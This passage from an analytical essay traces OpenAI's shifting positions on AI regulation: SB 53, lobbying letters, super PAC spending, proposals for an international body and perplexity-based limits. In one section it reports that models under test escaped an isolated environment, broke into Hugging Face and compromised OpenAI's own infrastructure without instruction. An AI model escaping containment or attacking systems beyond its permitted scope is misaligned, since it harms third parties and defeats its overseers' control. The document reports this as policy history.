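With the moratorium gone, California could go ahead with SB 53. Wiener based the bill on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The new bill again used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties applied to developers that also had more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they released a new model. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

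The bill did not ban dangerous releases or specify which safety standards companies must adopt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors had also made concessions to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he would require independent audits, so the final bill required less of OpenAI than he had proposed. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other developers had already made.

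OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. The letter was titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* and did not name the bill. In it, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially tests that depend on secret information. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, and warned against an AI version of California's environmental review law, which housing and infrastructure developers often blame for delays.

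OpenAI would have qualified immediately. Lehane wrote that the company had announced that it intended to sign the European code and had formally committed to working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, on testing its models. The request also appears in OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which is publicly available on its website.

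The European half of the proposal is defensible. The code sets out ways to comply with binding duties under the EU AI Act, and Lehane pointed out that many of them resemble what California was considering. Requiring a company that follows the code to do similar paperwork twice would add little safety. The federal half is much weaker, because a developer could satisfy California by voluntarily agreeing to have its models tested, even if the agreement did not require it to publish anything or protect employees who reported dangers. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the critic nomadsvagabonds called the whole request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator. The request is also somewhat at odds with Lehane's March submission, in which he complained that state laws "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" would help China.

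Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Goryachev (2026) wrote that it did, while noting that the company asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* likewise referred to OpenAI's complaints that regulation would stifle innovation. But OpenAI is not among the eight opponents, all business associations, that the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists as of 9 September, and the Assembly committee did not name it as an opponent two days later. These lists are imperfect evidence, as the Senate's list of supporters omits Anthropic, which the Assembly committee counted as one. Still, they suggest that OpenAI did not formally register opposition as a company. It instead lobbied for an exemption from most of the bill's duties, which can reasonably count as opposition to applying the law to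 OpenAI.

The legislature accepted a small part of the idea. The final bill let the state's emergency services office designate federal incident-reporting rules or guidance that developers could follow instead of California's, but only if the federal standards met certain conditions. A company therefore could not avoid the law just by signing an agreement.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic preferred federal rules, but it supported SB 53. In CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, it said that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, his office (2025) said that the federal government had failed to enact a comprehensive policy and that SB 53 filled the gap.

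### Different treatment for superintelligence

Six weeks later, OpenAI returned to superintelligence in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, which distinguishes two views of AI. On one view, AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, as the printing press did, and that ordinary public policy can handle. OpenAI applied this view to systems "at around today's capability levels". It wanted most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of such systems to face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and no "50-state patchwork".

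On the other view, superintelligence could arrive faster than society can adapt. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we should also not expect typical regulation to be able to do much". It expected to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It also thought safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down, and that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system they cannot control.

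Altman, Brockman and Sutskever drew the same distinction in 2023, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's position had some continuity. The company could oppose a state law on existing models and still want international coordination on much more powerful ones. But its proposal had become vaguer by November 2025, when it called for cooperation between governments without giving any body the powers of the inspectorate it had wanted in 2023. National rules had also been a step toward the international agency in the earlier plan, but OpenAI now doubted that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence.

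The exemption for existing systems had also expanded to cover more capable models. "Today's capability levels" in November 2025 were far above those of GPT-4, the frontier model when Altman first testified. OpenAI thought its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". If a company renews the exemption every time its models improve, the stricter regime may never begin. OpenAI could have met this objection by naming a capability at which ordinary treatment would end, such as the ability to automate AI research, but it still had not defined the threshold.

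### Leading the Future and Brockman's donation

By then people connected with OpenAI were also spending money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates favourable to the AI industry, launched in August 2025. It wanted a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws, which was close to what OpenAI had asked the White House for. Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million that year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $50 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

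Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Such a group raises a large sum, attacks a few candidates who favour strict regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Other politicians see what happened to the targets and may decide that a regulatory bill is not worth the trouble, so the spending can have effects well beyond the races where it is spent.

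The main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. The act regulates the security of frontier models, and before it passed, Lehane had asked Congress to protect participating companies from laws of that kind.

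Leading the Future spent against Bores, while Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation, spent in his favour. Sledge found that together they put $21.3 million into the contest, more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. These combined totals do not show how much Leading the Future alone spent against him. In the general election campaign that followed, Leading the Future spent modestly and mostly in safe seats, which Sledge attributed to public anger about data centres and lost jobs.

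The Brockmans' donation was personal, so it is not direct evidence of OpenAI's policy. Public First also received personal money, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went toward elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to such groups before the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million. That total covers both companies and individuals, including donors on opposing sides, so it does not show how much OpenAI itself gave or what the money was meant to achieve.

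Even so, Brockman was OpenAI's president and had signed the 2023 post, and two years later he was paying for a campaign against Bores, who had written a much milder law. He could have believed that national and international bodies should handle frontier safety and that state laws get in the way. That would be consistent with the company's lobbying, but it does not explain how defeating Bores would bring a national or international regulator closer. In a May 2026 interview, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

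Some OpenAI staff saw the donation as the company's leaders trying to block regulation. OpenAI responded in a mid-2026 blog post that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". Ten days later, in June, Brockman told staff in a message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give a second $25 million in early 2026, but the money had not arrived, and Brockman wrote that they had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July, some employees pledged more than $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The alliance later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal.

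## Renewed calls for limits and new positions on state law in 2026

In June 2026, the same month Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the super PAC more money, Altman revived the proposal for an international body. He had hinted at it in April, when OpenAI published principles saying it expected periods of working with governments and "international agencies" to solve serious safety problems before going further. On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They wanted it to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up.

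Altman and Pachocki wanted the organisation because commercial and national competition is hard to escape. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but most of that disadvantage disappears if an international body slows everyone down. They did not mention inspections, audits, a threshold or a start date, so the organisation had the same purpose as the agency proposed in 2023 but lacked its stated powers. In the same post, they made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and said they thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. On that timetable, governments would have less than two years to build the organisation before the period when they thought it would matter most.

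### Altman at the Security Council

Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that OpenAI gave more detail on 21 September, after talks between the United States and China. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The company wanted the United States to lead.

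Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists his requests as international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share safety incidents. Governments could agree to these measures more easily than to an inspectorate, because none of them would give foreign officials access to American data centres.

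Even so, the timing was poor, because President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. The US government has authority over OpenAI and most of its main rivals, so an international agency without American support could do little about them. The power over the chip supply chain that Altman had cited in 2023 helps only if the US government wants global rules.

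Altman also told the Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past", he said, and he promised to do so again. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

He was less confident in private. In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. A detailed Chinese summary by 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, describes them:

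- an international body like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards, which Altman favoured;
- the "Demis plan", after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, under which the main developers would in effect merge, or pool their results, in an institution like the European physics laboratory CERN;
- the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which the first company to build self-improving AI would deprive all the others of computing power.

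Altman called the last one obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness. The other two closely resemble the agency and the joint government project in the 2023 post. He said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for.

According to people who heard him speak, he also conceded that the first two would need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime. This is in some tension with what he had told the Security Council a few weeks earlier. The two statements are compatible if he meant that OpenAI could pause briefly but could not risk falling behind for long. That is also the best argument for an agency, since companies in this position need somebody else to slow them all down. But it means OpenAI would keep roughly its rivals' pace until such an agency existed.

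OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were further along with a smaller project, a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" that they planned to open by early 2027. It would support independent assessors working inside the companies and set rules for reporting incidents. The three companies still disagreed about whether it should test models itself. The plan fits the sequence set out in 2023, in which companies would start voluntarily and governments would follow.

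### The November 2026 proposal and the 2023 post

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* jointly with Altman and Brockman, two of the three signatories of the 2023 post. It called for AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

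Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had thought superintelligence would be very hard to stop, partly because it was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying. Both are still true, so the promise would achieve little if only OpenAI made it. They acknowledged this by asking every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

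They proposed to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a language model predicts text it did not see in training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the words or word fragments that come next.

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, left undefined | A series of levels; the first depends on whether people can still monitor what models do, with no figure |
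| Measure | Computing power and energy use; none for the yearly limit on capability growth | Perplexity |
| Inspector | An international authority like the IAEA | None named |
| Penalty | None named, though the authority could restrict deployment | None named |
| Role of governments | Could run a joint project, adopt national rules and support an international authority | Labs agree on limits; "society" decides how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence |

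The new proposal is better on measurement. A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had published OpenAI's perplexity scores, although Pachocki knew they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It quoted an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to computing power, because much progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Altman had described the same problem to Senator Ossoff in 2023.

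Perplexity has its own problems as a legal limit. Scores depend on the text, and OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Other labs would need a common test set that stays out of their training data. The score also describes a model after its initial training, so it misses abilities developers add later through further training or better tools. Language models already predict text better than people do, which makes perplexity an awkward unit for a limit defined "relative to people". Researchers would first have to find the score, if one exists, at which humans can no longer monitor a model.

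Altman and Brockman chose perplexity as their new measure but did not say who would check it. That omission matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, because perplexity is harder to check than the old measure, computing power. Outsiders can estimate computing power from chip purchases and electricity use, but they cannot learn a model's perplexity unless they have access to the model or trust the company's figures.

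OpenAI gave governments a larger role in other statements. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through both agreements among labs and government intervention, and promised concrete proposals soon. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that Lehane told them OpenAI would talk more about "speed limits", which they describe as mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. The November post is therefore probably not the company's whole plan, but the 2023 post was still clearer about who would enforce limits.

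### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's position on American law had changed earlier, after an accident. In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI said in its October blueprint that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

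Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions over a weekend. It stressed that employees made decisions at every stage, including how closely to supervise the models and how soon to resume testing them after a partial fix. This is a fair objection to treating the incident mainly as a gap in the law, since OpenAI did not need a law to supervise its own experiment.

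*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, because the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. On 21 August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin called OpenAI the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

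According to Constantin, OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack, but read literally, it would exclude a model that destroyed another company's data without reading it. A few weeks later, OpenAI widened the wording to include altering or destroying protected systems. Under that version, developers would have to promptly notify the affected parties in writing.

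SB 1047 would have covered some of what OpenAI requested. Its duties would have begun before training, and developers would have had to report incidents, including cases in which a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have met that definition. But OpenAI's 2026 request shows that it now accepted state rules for models that nobody outside the company had used, on a subject that Kwon had wanted to leave to the federal government.

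### National rules and four California bills

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, and shared ways to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates human intentions or established limits. The rules would apply to the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned.

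Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership. His new list is much closer to what Altman requested in 2023, but it includes neither a licence nor a new agency to grant one. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, slightly overstates Lehane's demands by including mandatory evaluations before deployment. Lehane described this requirement as OpenAI's internal practice for its Astra model and did not ask Congress to impose it on everyone.

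He also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature.

| Bill | Main provision | OpenAI's earlier position, as Lehane described it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks | Preferred that the federal government require such assessments |
| AB 1405 | Registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Not specified |
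| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Had recently signalled support |
| AB 1864 | Federal screening standards for companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment to produce them | Not specified |

Lehane wrote that all four were on their way to Newsom. Stanciuc reported that the governor had signed two of them the day before, but did not name them or make clear what happened to the other two. Lehane said OpenAI had not endorsed "some of these bills" in the past and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities, but he did not say which bills. His admission may cover anything from silence to active lobbying against them. SB 1119 was probably the easiest to support, since OpenAI also backs enforceable rules on teen safety in its general policy agenda.

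Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" two older state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That may have been true by September 2026, but in 2025 he had asked both California and the federal government for ways around such laws.

### Hypocrisy and the choice of venue

In August, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen accused the AI industry's giants of hypocrisy for warning of cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). This general criticism fits OpenAI quite well. The company helped to oppose SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for protection from state safety laws in 2025, and in 2026 its own models attacked another business without triggering any duty to report it. On this view, OpenAI deserves little credit for changing its mind, because its delay had already left the public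 with weaker protection.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest where OpenAI describes its record as if its position had never changed, as in Lehane's sentence about SB 53. A short account of what the company had asked for in 2025 would have been more candid. Changing position is not hypocritical in itself, and a company that learns from an accident should ask for better rules.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offered a different explanation. Stan noted that OpenAI was praising state laws while super PACs backed by its president and by Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override them. Stan argued that these positions are consistent if OpenAI's constant concern is "who holds the pen". OpenAI preferred Congress when California had a strict bill ready and Congress did not. It then offered the White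 House a voluntary scheme, and in 2026 it supplied its own amendments to SB 53 and helped plan a standards authority with its main competitors. In each case the company would have had a good chance of shaping the text.

This explains a lot, but almost any lobbying would fit it, since companies try to influence the rules they ask for. Some of OpenAI's choices in 2026 fit less well. It endorsed four finished bills that it could no longer change, and its proposed change to SB 53 would have given the company new duties after a failure like the one it had just had. Brockman had also stopped giving to the super PAC by then, at least temporarily.

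Lehane's explanation was that AI had advanced faster than policy. He pointed to Astra's abilities and to research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. He also argued that laboratories largely set their own rules, that public standards would spread power more widely, and that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. His point about capabilities is consistent with the 2023 post, which reserved strict rules for much stronger models, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said in advance which abilities would change its position. Politics may also have played a part. VandeHei and Allen reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August for a Washington in which Democrats would probably have more power.

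Lehane used the phrase "reverse federalism" to explain why a company that wanted national rules would support state laws. Under this approach, states would adopt similar safeguards, which would become a national baseline in practice and which Congress could eventually write into federal law. This partly addresses Kwon's earlier concern about a patchwork of state laws, because states that copy one another do not create fifty different sets of rules. It also weakens OpenAI's case against SB 1047, since a California law on frontier models could have started the same process two years earlier.

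Lehane's post did not say whether federal law should preempt the state laws once Congress acted. He wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which suggests that standards could keep rising, but he supported state action only "until Congress acts", which suggests that state action might end at that point. If Congress set a maximum standard instead of a minimum one, OpenAI would get the single national regime it asked for in 2025, but this time with binding rules.
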